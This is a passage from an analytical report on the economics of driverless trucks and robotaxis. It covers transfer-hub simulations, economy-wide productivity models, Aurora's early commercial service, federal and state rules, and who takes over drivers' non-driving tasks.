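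Driverless trucks reduce the miles driven because they do not have to return home and have no legal limit on their daily hours. After each delivery, a truck can take the nearest waiting load, so only a third of the driverless miles in the model were empty. Even if driverless trucks cost as much per mile as ordinary ones, the network would save about 10 per cent. If they cost 40 per cent less per mile, the total saving would no longer exceed 40 per cent, because the miles still driven at full price would outweigh the benefit of driving fewer miles.

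Better planning raised the estimated savings without any change to the trucks, hubs or prices. In *Optimization Models for Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks*, Lee, Dalmeijer and Van Hentenryck (2022) planned the same orders with a stronger algorithm, which cut the driverless miles to 122,658, within 0.5 per cent of the theoretical minimum. The estimated savings rose from 27–40 per cent to 32–44 per cent.

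The group then extended the method to the whole country in *Optimizing Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks* (Lee, Dalmeijer and colleagues, 2024). The study used 6,842 Ryder loads from four weeks of October 2019, all with an empty trip home, and placed 100 hubs at existing truck stops. Savings ranged from 20 per cent with 50 driverless trucks and a 25 per cent discount to 37 per cent with 250 trucks and a 40 per cent discount. The table breaks down the saving at a 25 per cent discount, using 17 hubs in the Southeast and 100 trucks nationally.

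| Simulation | From driving fewer miles | From cheaper miles | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast, first schedule | 9.6% | 17.6% | 27.1% |
| Southeast, improved schedule | 16.4% | 15.9% | 32.2% |
| National | 13.0% | 12.2% | 25.2% |

With good planning, about half of the saving comes from rescheduling and would remain even if driverless trucks were no cheaper per mile. This supports the claim that reorganisation matters, but nearly all of the reorganisation happens inside the carrier. Customers keep their docks, and their appointments move by no more than about an hour.

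Changing the customers' timetables added little to the saving. Nationally, widening the window around each pickup from one hour to two cut total cost by 0.9 to 1.8 per cent, and a 24-hour window could cut it by at most 5.3 per cent. The driverless trucks were mostly idle at weekends because Ryder had planned the loads around human drivers. The simulations don't measure the value of faster docks, because they assign no cost to time spent waiting there.

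Pooling loads over a wide area mattered more. When Lee and colleagues tied each driverless truck to loads starting in one state, the saving fell to between 13 and 21 per cent, whereas planning by larger region kept most of it. Planning a week ahead was almost as good as planning a month ahead, but with planning one day at a time, trucks ended up in the wrong places and carried far fewer loads. A carrier that learns of its loads the day before would have to change its booking arrangements to get the full saving.

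### What the simulations leave out

The Ryder orders favour the hub network because the ordinary trucks always return empty. In the invented example, if an ordinary truck found a paying load for the return trip, carrying the first load would cost the equivalent of 300 miles, less than the hub route's 376.

For the real orders, detours to the 17 hubs increased the total loaded distance by 25 per cent. With the improved schedule and a 25 per cent discount, the network costs less than ordinary trucks only if those trucks run more than about 26 per cent of their miles empty. With a 40 per cent discount, the threshold drops to about 14 per cent. These thresholds are slightly too high, because a planner would use the hubs only for orders that gained from them, and freight that offers ordinary trucks more return loads would also give driverless trucks shorter empty trips. Still, a carrier that already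 fills its trucks in both directions should expect a much smaller saving than Ryder's.

The comparison is also between an optimised driverless network and Ryder's existing operation. Ordinary trucks might achieve some of the gain from pooling too, if their drivers swapped trailers at the same hubs and each turned back towards home with a new load. Drivers' hours and home bases would limit this, but the researchers did not test by how much.

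The simulations assume a reorganised network and include the cost of its miles, but they leave out most of its labour. A rate of $2 a mile has to cover the driver's time at docks as well as at the wheel. When the highway miles move to a driverless truck, the dock time stays with the local drivers, whose legs average only about 45 miles including empty running. At $2 a mile, an average leg earns about $89 to cover the truck, fuel, driving and waiting. If local drivers spent two hours at each dock that this rate did not cover, their wages at $30 an hour would add $120 to an order, half of the $240 that the hub route saved in the first study. Dalmeijer and Van Hentenryck also found that many hubs had too little local work to keep a driver busy all week. They suggested handing that work to other firms or combining it with other local jobs, either of which would require new contracts.

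Lee and colleagues left the cost of hub staff to future work, but by a rough calculation it could exceed the saving. In the national simulation with 100 trucks, the saving is worth about $1.7 million over four weeks, and 4,828 loads pass through two hubs each. That is about 97 handovers per hub, or between three and four a day. One worker on duty around the clock at every hub, at $30 an hour, would cost $2 million, more than the whole saving. If carriers paid only for the half-hour that each handover takes, the bill would be about $145,000, or 9 per cent of the saving. Carriers could get close to that lower share by sharing hubs, since ten similar fleets could keep the same hubs staffed day and night for about 12 per cent of each fleet's saving.

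Lee and colleagues also calculated that 100 driverless trucks costing up to $250,000 each would pay for themselves in less than 18 months, and that a fleet of ten would do so within six. The first few trucks do best because they take the most profitable loads in the busiest regions. But those payback times exclude spending on the hubs, which would be hardest to spread across a fleet of only ten. Making handovers slower, by raising the time for each loading or unloading from half an hour to two hours, reduced the national saving only modestly because the program sent fewer loads through the hubs.

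### How much of the driving is within reach

The simulations assume that a driverless truck can use any highway on any day. Researchers tested how much this matters with the 2017 Commodity Flow Survey, a federal sample of American shipments. They used Google Maps to route about 1.5 million truck shipments of more than 150 miles, and counted stretches with an average speed of at least 50 miles an hour as highway. They then estimated what share of drivers' hours a hub network could take over.

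If driverless trucks ran only in the sunny southern states where developers were testing them, the share of hours would be 10 per cent. Including the rest of the country from April to September, when snow is rare, would raise it to more than half. Including trips of over 500 miles year-round would add another 33 per cent, and running on every highway in every season would bring the total to 94 per cent. Weather and permitted routes could therefore limit the technology much more than docks do, at least at first.

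The 94 per cent differs from the share of drivers' work that ATRI or J.B. Hunt would measure, because the researchers counted the ten-hour rests that drivers must take on long trips as hours saved and left out loading and waiting. A 1,000-mile trip might take 16 hours on the highway and one on local roads. If the rest counts as highway time, the highway accounts for 26 of 27 hours, or 96 per cent. Without the rest, and with two hours added at each dock, it accounts for 16 of 21, or 76 per cent. On a trip with four hours of highway driving, half an hour of local driving and the same dock time, the highway share would be 47 per cent.

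The same researchers doubted that new local jobs would make up for lost highway work. They calculated that even if cheaper trucking increased freight by half, the share of today's hours lost to automation would fall only from 94 to 89 per cent. That calculation leaves out dock time too, so it understates how much local work extra freight would create. They interviewed only a few drivers, but most said that short trips with unpaid waiting would not appeal to them, so carriers might have to pay local drivers more than the hub simulations assume.

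### Consultants' forecasts and the assumed discount

Consultancies and banks published the best-known figures before any driverless heavy truck entered commercial service on public roads. In 2013 Morgan Stanley put the potential American saving at $168 billion a year. In 2018 McKinsey estimated that full autonomy could cut the total cost of owning a truck by 45 per cent, and Roland Berger forecast that transfer hubs would cut operating costs by 22 to 40 per cent. According to Dalmeijer and Van Hentenryck, Roland Berger compared the costs of single trips and did not count the empty miles a driverless truck drives to its next load.

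These firms sell advice or financial services to companies that might invest in the technology, which gives them some reason to publish large numbers. Ryder also has an interest, since it runs trucks for other companies and could run hub networks for them. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but the figures are forecasts of what carriers could achieve, and Roland Berger's assumes the hub network.

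Dalmeijer and Van Hentenryck concluded that the savings Roland Berger forecast may be achievable in practice. Their results show that empty miles need not eliminate the saving, but they do not show that driverless miles will be cheap, because the researchers assumed a 25 per cent discount. They called that figure conservative because an earlier cost analysis had put driverless trucks at 29 to 45 per cent cheaper per mile.

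Drivers' pay makes up roughly 40 per cent of the cost of trucking, or about 80 cents per mile when a mile costs $2. If the carrier gets a 25 per cent discount, it saves 50 cents, which leaves 30 cents to pay for sensors, software, remote assistance and the developer's profit. A 40 per cent discount leaves nothing for these unless the truck also saves fuel or spreads its purchase cost over more miles. The upper ends of the simulated ranges therefore require both a driving system that costs nearly nothing and a truck that is used much more.

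### Two million fewer drivers

The simplest estimate for the whole economy is the 1.7 per cent gain that Brynjolfsson and colleagues expected from replacing two million drivers. In 2016 American private industry employed 3.5 million drivers, including truckers and taxi, bus and delivery drivers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues supposed that autonomous vehicles would let 1.5 million people do the same work. Private employment outside farming was 122 million, so the economy could produce the same output with 120 million workers, raising output per worker by a factor of 122/120. Spread over ten years, this gain would add about 0.17 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

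The calculation ignores reorganisation, which could raise or lower the gain. It includes no mechanics, hub staff or loaders to take over what drivers did besides driving. If other people have to do a quarter of the displaced hours, the same output needs 120.5 million workers, and productivity rises by a factor of 122/120.5, or about 1.2 per cent. The number of drivers that vehicles can replace matters even more. The table repeats the calculation with 400,000 drivers, the top of Gittleman and Monaco's range for long-distance heavy-truck drivers.

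| Drivers no longer needed | Other staff needed instead | Gain in output per worker | Gain per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000,000 | None | 1.7% | 0.17 points |
| 2,000,000 | 500,000 | 1.2% | 0.12 points |
| 400,000 | None | 0.33% | 0.03 points |
| 400,000 | 100,000 | 0.25% | 0.02 points |

However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted that they had left out gains from changes that could accompany the vehicles. For example, private cars stand parked about 95 per cent of the time. If people in dense cities summoned shared driverless cars instead, each car would carry passengers for more of the day and the country would need fewer cars. Redesign would have to raise output across the economy by only about 0.4 per cent to make up for the extra half-million staff.

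The size of the gain also depends on what the freed drivers do next. If they stay out of work, output per worker rises by 1.7 per cent but the country produces no more than before. If they move to other jobs, they will probably add roughly what employers pay them, which is well below the average output of an American worker. Heavy-truck drivers in the trucking industry earned about $47,400 a year in 2019. Two million people at that wage would add about $95 billion of output, just under 0.5 per cent of the economy in 2018. This estimate is rough because taxi and bus drivers earn different amounts, but national income would probably rise by much less than 1.7 per cent.

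The pace of automation was also a guess. Brynjolfsson and colleagues quoted a more cautious forecast by the economist Frank Levy, that automation would leave the United States with about 55,000 fewer long-distance truck drivers in 2024 than it would have had without it. Even that forecast assumed too fast a pace, because Aurora did not start its driverless truck service until 2025.

### A model of the whole economy

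A fuller estimate comes from a computable general equilibrium model, which represents all industries, the households that buy from them, and the limits on labour and capital. In the model, firms choose their inputs to keep costs down, and prices and wages adjust as they do. Economists run it with and without driverless trucks and compare the results. An early version of *Evaluating the impact of automation in long-haul trucking in the United States* (Nassios, Waschik and colleagues, 2020), held by the Global Trade Analysis Project, gives a preliminary estimate that automating long-haul trucking would raise American output by about 0.3 per cent over 30 years.

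Taylor and Waschik (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Automation in Long-Haul Trucking Using USAGE-Hwy*, updated the model and raised the estimated gain to between 0.35 and 0.40 per cent by 2050, or $72–84 billion in an economy the size of 2018's. The range covers slow, medium and fast adoption. Their main assumptions for for-hire trucking, which serves outside customers, are listed below.

| Item | Assumption for an automated truck | Effect once the whole industry has adopted |
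|---|---|---|
| Labour | 80% of long-haul drivers no longer needed | About 24% less labour per unit of output |
| Trucks and other capital | 45% saving | 18.5% less capital per unit of output |
| Fuel | 5.22% saving | 2.15% less fuel per unit of output |
| Driving system | $100,000 extra per truck, falling to $50,000 | About 2.3% more investment by 2050 |

The effects are smaller than the assumptions because the model counts only about half of for-hire drivers as long-haul. It counts only 8 per cent of drivers in companies' own fleets as long-haul, so those fleets need only about 4 per cent less labour.

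The treatment of non-driving work rests on a 2015 McKinsey Global Institute estimate that existing technology could automate 81.4 per cent of a heavy-truck driver's working time. Nassios and colleagues used this figure as a ceiling on the share of drivers' pay that carriers could save, because even long-haul drivers have other tasks that are hard to automate. Taylor and Waschik rounded it to 80 per cent but gave a different reason, which was that some trucks would still need drivers for dangerous goods, valuable cargo or border crossings.

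The two readings imply very different amounts of reorganisation. If one truck in five keeps its driver, the other four run without one and carriers reorganise nothing. If a fifth of every driver's work remains, carriers must find people to do a few hours of it at each end of every trip. In the Ryder simulation, local drivers covered about 22 per cent of the network's miles, so the 80 per cent ceiling could, by coincidence, account for them, but it would then leave no allowance for dock time or hub staff.

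NBER's *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Long-Haul Trucking* (2025), a set of slides on the same research, acknowledges that the model has no hubs and so leaves out the extra local driving they would create. The model includes the cost of the driving equipment but not reorganisation by carriers and warehouses. Unlike the hub studies, it lets customers switch to cheaper trucks. If adoption is fast, for-hire trucking in the model carries about 8 per cent more by 2050 than it otherwise would, and railways carry about 10 per cent less.

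The weakest assumption is the capital saving, which applies McKinsey's 45 per cent cut in the total cost of owning a truck to capital alone. If that total included wages and fuel, as such totals usually do, the model counts part of those savings twice. Longer running hours also save less capital than they seem to. Taylor and Waschik reported that a highway tractor lasts about a million miles, which takes about nine years on long hauls. A truck that drives twice as far each year would wear out in half the time, so a carrier would buy about as many trucks per mile as before. It would save interest and could switch to newer models sooner, but its capital costs would probably not fall by 45 per cent.

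The shares of the economy that Taylor and Waschik reported show how much these assumptions matter. Savings within trucking supply about 0.23 points of the 0.40 per cent gain under fast adoption, and most of the rest comes from extra investment across the economy. Labour accounts for about 0.16 points of the trucking savings and capital for about 0.07. If the capital saving disappeared and carriers saved only half of long-haul drivers' time, in line with J.B. Hunt's figure for driving, the trucking savings would fall to about 0.10 points. Trucking accounts for 2.1 per cent of the American economy, according to the slides, so even halving all the labour and capital it uses would raise national output by only about 1 per cent.

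Adoption is already behind the modelled schedule. In their fast-adoption scenario, Taylor and Waschik projected about 169,000 driverless long-haul trucks by 2027, whereas Aurora's target for the end of 2026 is 200. The 2025 slides count years from when the technology first goes on sale, and include a warning that the research reflects an understanding of the industry that is five or six years old. A later start would not by itself shrink the eventual gain. But the model can't be used to tell whether a slow start comes from the vehicles or from the work around them, because in it every adopting firm converts a ninth of its fleet each year and gets the full saving from each truck as soon as it arrives.

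## Driverless trucks in service: who does the rest of the driver's job

Driverless trucks in service are a better test than the models, because somebody had to inspect, fuel and release each one before it left. Aurora has the longest record on American highways, and its rival Kodiak has a record on private roads in the Texas oilfields.

### One driverless load to El Paso

If Aurora carries the drinks company's trailer instead, with transfer hubs at both ends, at least six groups of people share the driver's old job.

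| Task | Who does it on a driverless load |
|---|---|
| Collecting the trailer | A local driver, who still waits if the warehouse uses live loading |
| Inspecting the truck | A specially trained inspector at the terminal |
| Coupling and fuelling | Terminal staff, or truck-stop staff in trials of refuelling on the road |
| Clearing it to leave | Terminal and control-room staff, who check the software, sensors and weather |
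| Watching the trip | Remote staff, who advise the truck but do not steer it |
| Meeting a roadside inspector | The truck reports its condition electronically, and officers stop it only for a visible hazard or a crash |
| Handling a breakdown | The truck pulls over and remote staff send a repair crew |
| Dealing with the receiver's dock | Another local driver, or the receiver's staff if the truck goes all the way |

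Inspection has changed most. In 2022 the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which represents the officials who check trucks at the roadside, approved a stricter inspection for driverless trucks. A trained employee of the carrier examines the truck before it leaves and may release it only if it has no defects. Further checks follow at set intervals on long trips. In return, officers normally let the truck bypass weigh stations. The carrier's employees now do work in its yard that a driver and a police officer used to share, while nothing has changed at the drinks company's warehouse.

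In mid-2026, Aurora was still testing weigh-station and fuel stops with supervisors aboard, while truck-stop staff filled the tank (Aurora, 2026). It plans to notify the staff automatically when a truck is due, so that they can secure it, fuel it and send it on. Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, called trucking a "plug-and-play market" because truck stops already exist. That is a fair point against the strong form of the claim that productivity gains depend on reorganising the work, because this reorganisation requires a contract and some training but no new buildings.

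Most of these workers, like the hub staff in the Ryder network, cost less per load as the fleet grows. Local drivers do not, because twice as many loads need about twice as many of their hours. Their waiting time is therefore the part of the old job that a bigger fleet does not reduce per load.

### Aurora's first year and the observer in the cab

Aurora's Dallas–Houston service began with one truck, carrying loads for Uber Freight and the carrier Hirschbach. Later in May 2025, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat. PACCAR, which makes the Peterbilt trucks, had asked for this because they contained prototype parts. Aurora said the person would only observe and was not needed for the truck to drive safely.

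The observer stayed for more than a year. Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) still described a fleet without a "partner-requested observer" as a future step, and the new trucks, built by International, began running with nobody behind the wheel only in late July 2026. Nearly all the driverless miles in the table below therefore had a paid person on board. They are good evidence about the driving system, but they did not reduce the hours people spent at the wheel.

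| Date | Trucks | Driverless miles since launch |
|---|---|---|
| Early May 2025 | 1 | 1,200 |
| July 2025 | 3 | Over 20,000 (to June) |
| October 2025 | 5 | Over 100,000 |
| January 2026 | Not given | Over 250,000 |
| April 2026 | Not given | Over 370,000 |
| July 2026 | About 25, of both models | Nearly 440,000 (to June) |
| December 2026 (target) | Over 200 | None given |

Aurora's weekly mileage did not rise in the first half of 2026. Its trucks passed 370,000 miles in April and covered at most 70,000 more by the end of June, or 5,400 to 8,000 a week depending on when in April they passed that mark. Two trucks could have driven all of those miles at the 4,000 a week that each Werner truck covered. The Werner figure implies about 225,000 miles a year per truck, 2.6 times ATRI's average for truckload carriers, but it comes from a handful of vehicles on a favourable route.

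Weather, permissions and hardware seem to have held the service back more than docks did. Bad weather constrained driving in Texas about 40 per cent of the time in 2025, according to Aurora's *AUR Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. The service began running at night only in July of that year (Aurora, *AUR Q2 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). New software has since let the trucks run driverless in rain, fog and heavy wind. Aurora has also become quick to add roads, clearing the Dallas–Laredo route for driverless trucks within six weeks of its first supervised runs there.

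Paxton lists developers that closed, sold up or abandoned highway trucks, among them Starsky Robotics, Locomation, Embark and Waymo's truck division. He blames regulation, safety concerns and the difficulty of the driving itself. A heavy truck needs a long distance to stop, so an error at highway speed is much more dangerous than one in a city. None of these developers got far enough for slow warehouses to become their main problem, so their exits are weak evidence for or against the need to reorganise work around driverless trucks.

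Aurora's trucking service is at a very early stage. In the quarter to June 2026 it earned $2 million from all its loads, including those with a supervising driver, and spent $7 million on providing them. Its operating loss was $266 million, mostly because of research and development spending. At about $2 a mile, the revenue implies around a million miles, of which driverless trucks drove well under 200,000. Providing the loads therefore cost roughly $7 a mile, several times the cost of ordinary trucking, though much of that spending would not rise in proportion to mileage.

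Aurora expects to have more than 200 driverless trucks at the end of 2026, bringing in about $80 million a year, or about $400,000 a truck. At $2 a mile, each truck would have to drive 200,000 miles a year, or about 3,850 a week. To meet that forecast, a typical truck in a large fleet would have to drive almost as many miles as the Werner trucks do now. Customers with slower docks or less freight at night would lower the average.

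The target also depends on how quickly Aurora's supplier Roush can fit the driving system to new trucks. Aurora expected to have 20 to 25 of them by the end of September, and expected Roush to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year in October. Going from 25 to 200 in three months would take about 58 trucks a month, or 70 per cent of that rate. In October 2026 FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported that Aurora expected its 2027 revenue to be 150 per cent higher than its late-2026 level. If that level is the $80 million rate, 2027 revenue would be about $200 million.

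### Hubs or the customer's own gate

Developers disagree about how much of the trip a driverless truck should cover. In Transport Topics' *Autonomous Truck Developers Set Stage for Large-Scale Deployment*, Lior Ron of Waabi, a Canadian developer, calls hubs "crutches for autonomy" and says they do not reflect how freight moves. Urmson also wants trucks to go directly to customers, and Aurora expects most of its 2026 revenue to come from runs between customers' sites.

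Ron is right about truckload carriage but wrong about parcel and less-than-truckload carriers. For a company like FedEx, which is one of Aurora's customers, a hub is one of the company's own depots.

The drinks company doesn't have to change anything if its freight goes through hubs. For direct service, it needs an agreed place for the truck to stop, a gate that can admit a vehicle with nobody to show papers, and an employee who knows how to couple the trailer and send the truck off. It also needs electronic delivery documents, night staff if trucks are to arrive at night, and a rule about who pays if the truck damages a dock.

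That effort saves a lot of labour even if loading stays slow. On the round numbers used for the El Paso load, a driver spends 15 hours, and the hub service with live loading takes six and a half hours of labour. If the truck instead goes all the way, with an employee at each warehouse spending half an hour on it and another half hour for inspection, the total is an hour and a half. The truck still stands idle during loading and unloading, but no worker has to wait with it. Drop-and-hook with hubs takes two and a half hours of labour but releases the truck sooner. The most productive arrangement would combine direct service with drop-and-hook.

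Much of what Aurora describes as delivery to customers' sites requires less of shippers than this, because its customers are mostly carriers. The sites it was preparing in spring 2026 belonged to Hirschbach, Werner and the sand haulier Detmar Logistics, and the work included having trucks drive themselves around the carriers' yards. If a Werner employee meets the truck in Werner's yard, a local driver still has to haul the trailer between the yard and the factory that loaded it. McLane, a food distributor, divides the work in the same way. Driverless trucks now carry its loads on the long haul, and its own drivers handle what it calls "the critical last mile" to restaurants.

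On Detmar's sand run, Aurora's trucks do reach a shipper. They drive between Detmar's base in Midland, Texas, and a Capital Sand mine at Monahans, some 50 miles along an interstate. On a trip that short, the time spent at each end greatly affects how many trips a truck can make. With two hours of driving per round trip and half an hour at each end, a truck that runs 22 hours a day makes seven round trips. With an hour and a half at each end, it makes four. Sand suits short runs because it can pour from a silo into the trailer in minutes, and nobody has to count pallets.

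### From hauling freight to renting out the driver

Under its present service, Transportation as a Service, Aurora holds the operating permits and runs and insures the trucks, so it has to redesign yards, inspections and fuelling itself. From 2027 it plans to move its customers to Driver as a Service, under which a carrier buys and manages the trucks and subscribes to the driving system. Aurora is aiming for revenue of more than $2 a mile for haulage and more than $0.85 a mile for the driving system, according to a Chinese news brief, 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026).

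The test case is Hirschbach, which signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2026 to own and operate 500 driverless trucks, with deliveries in 2027 and 2028. If each truck drove 200,000 miles a year, the subscription would bring Aurora about $85 million annually. Aurora was still negotiating a final contract at the end of July. Richard Stocking, Hirschbach's chief executive, said the trucks would take the longer and less popular routes and leave drivers with more flexible work.

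Drivers' pay comes to about 80 cents a mile when trucking costs $2 a mile, so a carrier that replaces its driver with the system at a subscription price of 85 cents a mile saves no money by the swap. It must also pay for the inspections, local drivers and yard staff. The gain has to come from elsewhere, most obviously from running each truck more miles.

Suppose a carrier spends $20,000 a year per truck on costs that depend on time, such as insurance, permits and interest. At ATRI's average of 87,280 miles a year, these costs come to 23 cents a mile. If a driverless truck covers 225,000 miles, they fall to 9 cents. The saving of 14 cents more than covers the 5 cents a mile by which the subscription exceeds a driver's wages. If slow docks hold the truck to 120,000 miles, the saving is only 6 cents, which leaves about 1 cent after the extra cost of the subscription. A 10 per cent cut in fuel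 use would add about 6 cents in either case. At these prices, much of the profit would depend on turnaround times, even though the saving in driving labour does not.

Aurora's price affects who gets the gain. If Aurora can provide the driving for 30 cents a mile and charges 85, the economy still saves 50 cents' worth of resources per mile, and Aurora keeps most of the saving. Competition might later bring the price down. When asked why carriers were signing up, Urmson said they wanted extra capacity and better use of their equipment much more than lower driver costs, as one would expect at this price.

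Forecasts of when driverless trucks will become cheaper than ordinary ones vary with the route. Axios' *The math is improving for autonomous trucks* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects them to be cheaper per mile in 2028, while the developer Bot Auto says its trucks already are between Houston and Dallas. Bot Auto's claim about its own best route is weak evidence about the average route.

Ownership also affects who has an incentive to reduce delays at warehouses. When Aurora owns the truck, it loses money each hour the truck stands at a warehouse, but it may have no direct contract with that warehouse. A carrier such as Hirschbach already negotiates detention fees and appointment times with shippers. Once it owns 500 expensive trucks, it has the reason and the contracts to demand faster turnarounds. But every carrier will have to work out its own procedures for inspection, release and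 breakdowns, whereas Aurora could work them out once.

Dispatch software has to change as well. A dispatcher normally picks a driver based on where they are, how many legal hours they have left and when they want to be home. A driverless truck has no limit on driving hours and no need to get home, but it can run only on approved roads in suitable weather. It also needs the trailer number, weight and appointment as data, because there is no driver to read a text message. In 2025 Aurora and McLeod Software, whose programs many American carriers use to manage loads, announced a link that lets dispatchers book and track driverless trucks on the same screen as their own trucks. Hubbard's study of on-board computers suggests that better dispatching can bring substantial gains, and a change to shared software can reach many carriers at once.

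Volvo's autonomous-transport business buys Aurora's driving system and sells complete haulage to shippers. It expects to have more than 300 driverless trucks by the end of 2027. Shippers that buy haulage from Volvo, or from Aurora today, can leave nearly all the redesign of the work to the seller.

### Sand and ore: sites built around the truck

Some companies have avoided most of these problems by using driverless trucks where one firm controls the roads and both ends of the trip. Kodiak moved its main effort from interstates to hauling sand for oil wells in West Texas. Its customer Atlas Energy Solutions, which mines the sand, owns the trucks and pays Kodiak for the driving system. Heavy Duty Trucking reported 10 driverless trucks there in the third quarter of 2025, and Paxton puts the fleet at about 35. Kodiak planned to return to highways in late 2026.

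Atlas had already built a 42-mile conveyor belt to carry sand from its mine towards the wells, which left trucks with short trips on private roads. A Kodiak executive said in The Trucker's *Autonomous trucks are here and ready to work* that the trucks run around the clock. Working out how much more productive the driverless trucks are would require figures for tonnes delivered per truck and per worker, and the conveyor would complicate any comparison with earlier years.

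Mining companies have published firmer numbers. Rio Tinto reported in 2018 that its driverless trucks in the Pilbara, an iron-ore region of Western Australia, had each worked about 700 hours more in 2017 than its ordinary trucks, and that their loading and hauling costs per unit were about 15 per cent lower. If an ordinary mine truck works 6,000 hours a year, 700 more is a gain of about 12 per cent. Fortescue, a neighbouring iron-ore company, reported that its driverless trucks were about 30 per cent more productive than the ones they replaced.

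Both companies measured their own results and had reason to present them well. They may also have put the new trucks in the pits where hauling was easiest. Still, a productivity gain is plausible, because driverless trucks do not stop for meals or shift changes, and mine truck drivers had little to do besides driving. A shovel fills the truck in a few minutes, the truck tips out its own load, and nobody has to strap down the ore or sign for it.

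The mines still had to reorganise. They set aside zones for the driverless trucks, fitted other vehicles with positioning equipment so that the trucks could avoid them, and moved supervision to control rooms. Rio Tinto's is in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres from its mines. Each mine had a single owner, who could order all these changes. In Norway, Volvo uses driverless trucks to haul limestone for the Brønnøy Kalk mine. Volvo is paid by the tonne delivered, so it decides how to staff the work.

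Mining provides the best evidence that driverless trucks can usefully raise output per truck, but that evidence does not separate the effect of the trucks from the effect of redesigning the pits. Mines are also a relatively easy place to achieve such gains. A highway truck whose driver is limited to 11 hours a day has more idle time to recover than a mine truck that already ran day and night with drivers working in shifts, but its docks are far harder to change than a pit.

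### Rules written for someone in the cab

Federal officials decided in 2018 that truck rules need not be read as requiring a human driver, so no national law forbids an empty cab. But several rules require things that only a person can do. For example, a driver must be satisfied that the truck is safe before setting off, a check that the new inspection programme covers.

Cargo is harder because the driver must check the straps on accessible loads, such as steel on a flatbed, within the first 50 miles and then at least every 150 miles or three hours. A flatbed going to El Paso would need checks at about 50, 200, 350 and 500 miles. Sealed trailers that the driver may not open are exempt, so the drinks company's cans need none of these stops. This helps explain why developers began with ordinary box trailers, and supports Viscelli's view that specialised loads are poor candidates.

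Breakdowns caused the longest dispute. The driver of a stopped truck must put out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles, within ten minutes. On a divided highway, the driver must walk 200 feet back to place the farthest one. In 2023 Aurora and Waymo asked to use flashing beacons mounted on the cab instead. The federal truck-safety agency refused in late 2024, saying that the companies had not shown the beacons to be as safe as the required devices, and Aurora challenged the refusal in court. In October 2025 the agency granted a temporary waiver that allowed beacons.

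Reorganising the work to comply with the old rule would have been very expensive. A person driving at 60 miles an hour can cover 10 miles in either direction in ten minutes, so one crew could protect a 20-mile stretch. The El Paso route would need 30 crews on duty day and night to place triangles for a few trucks. Allowing trucks to use warning beacons instead makes these crews unnecessary. In May 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives voted 62 to 2 for a transport bill that would permit beacons permanently and set national rules for driverless trucks. The bill had not become law when Aurora reported on it in July.

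States add their own conditions. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires companies running driverless commercial vehicles to get the state's authorisation and give emergency services a plan for dealing with them. California long barred driverless heavy trucks. Its motor vehicle department has now adopted rules that allow those of 10,001 pounds or more, according to The Road to Autonomy's *Truckin' Autonomously Up to Dallas*, and Aurora has applied to begin the required testing with drivers aboard.

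The Teamsters, the main American truckers' union, backed California bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person in every heavy driverless truck. The union argued that a computer might fail in ways that require someone at the scene, that the public should not bear the risk of an experiment with 80,000-pound vehicles, and that the jobs support families and towns. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills, saying that state regulators already had the powers they needed.

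The union's case for keeping a person in the cab has some merit beyond safety. That person could put out warning triangles, check straps, talk to inspectors and deal with the dock, so the carrier would have to reorganise almost nothing. But the carrier would still pay a wage for every truck on the move, as under Otto's plan in 2016, and would now also pay Aurora's 85 cents a mile.

Aurora's record is still too short to show whether trucks are safe enough with nobody in the cab. The company reports no collisions caused by its system in 440,000 driverless miles. But fatal truck crashes in the United States happen less than twice per 100 million truck miles, so even a system ten times as dangerous as the average truck would very probably have had no fatal crashes over that distance. The fleet will have to drive hundreds of millions of miles before deaths alone can show whether it is safe enough,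 though minor crashes will give evidence sooner.

### The hours behind each load

Aurora publishes figures on its miles, trucks, revenue, punctuality and collisions. Judging its productivity also requires the hours of paid work behind each load, including those of terminal staff, remote staff, repair crews and local drivers who work for other firms. Aurora reports the cost of providing the service as a single figure in its quarterly accounts, without the hours worked.

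The omission could change the answer completely. The table shows two sets of invented figures for the El Paso load with hubs and live loading. In the low case, terminal staff are busy and each remote worker looks after 20 trucks. In the high case, terminal staff spend much of their time waiting for the next truck, each remote worker looks after three trucks, and repair crews have long drives.

| Work per load | Low case, hours | High case, hours |
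|---|---|---|
| Inspection, coupling and fuelling | 1 | 3 |
| Local drivers, including waiting at docks | 5 | 7 |
| Remote staff | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Repair crews | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Total | 6.6 | 14.8 |

An ordinary driver takes about 15 hours. Output per hour of labour more than doubles in the low-labour case and barely changes in the high-labour case. The trucks could be perfectly punctual and have a clean safety record in either case. An observer in the cab would add ten hours to each, so even the low-labour case would use more labour than an ordinary truck.

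Load-by-load figures would also leave out the cost of Aurora's engineers. The company employed about 1,800 people at the end of 2024. If each driverless truck does the work of 2.6 average truckload drivers, as the Werner mileage suggests, Aurora would need about 700 trucks to replace as many drivers as it has employees. That is more than three times its 2026 target.

Carriers are in a better position than developers to find out how much of the saving comes from the truck and how much from the new way of working. Werner and Hirschbach run ordinary and driverless trucks for similar customers, and when Hirschbach owns its driverless fleet it will pay for the inspectors, yard staff and local drivers directly. It could then separate the two sources of saving by recording those workers' hours for each load and comparing hub routes, direct routes and ordinary trucks over the same distances.

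## Robotaxis in service: cleaning, closing doors, rescue and help for passengers

Robotaxis have replaced far more human driving than driverless trucks have. Waymo had about 4,000 robotaxis in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), whereas Aurora had about 25 driverless trucks in summer 2026. A taxi driver has fewer side tasks than a trucker, but a robotaxi still needs cleaning and charging, and somebody has to rescue it when it gets stuck.

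### Who took over the driver's other tasks

| Task | Who does it for Waymo |
|---|---|
| Cleaning | Remote staff check the cabin, and depot staff clean it |
| Charging and minor repairs | Depot staff and mechanics |
| Loading luggage | The passenger |
| Returning lost property | Depot staff, once the passenger reports it |
| Closing doors | The passenger or, failing that, a paid gig worker |
| Choosing where to stop | Software |
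| Helping disabled passengers | Support staff by voice, or a human driver in an accessible van |
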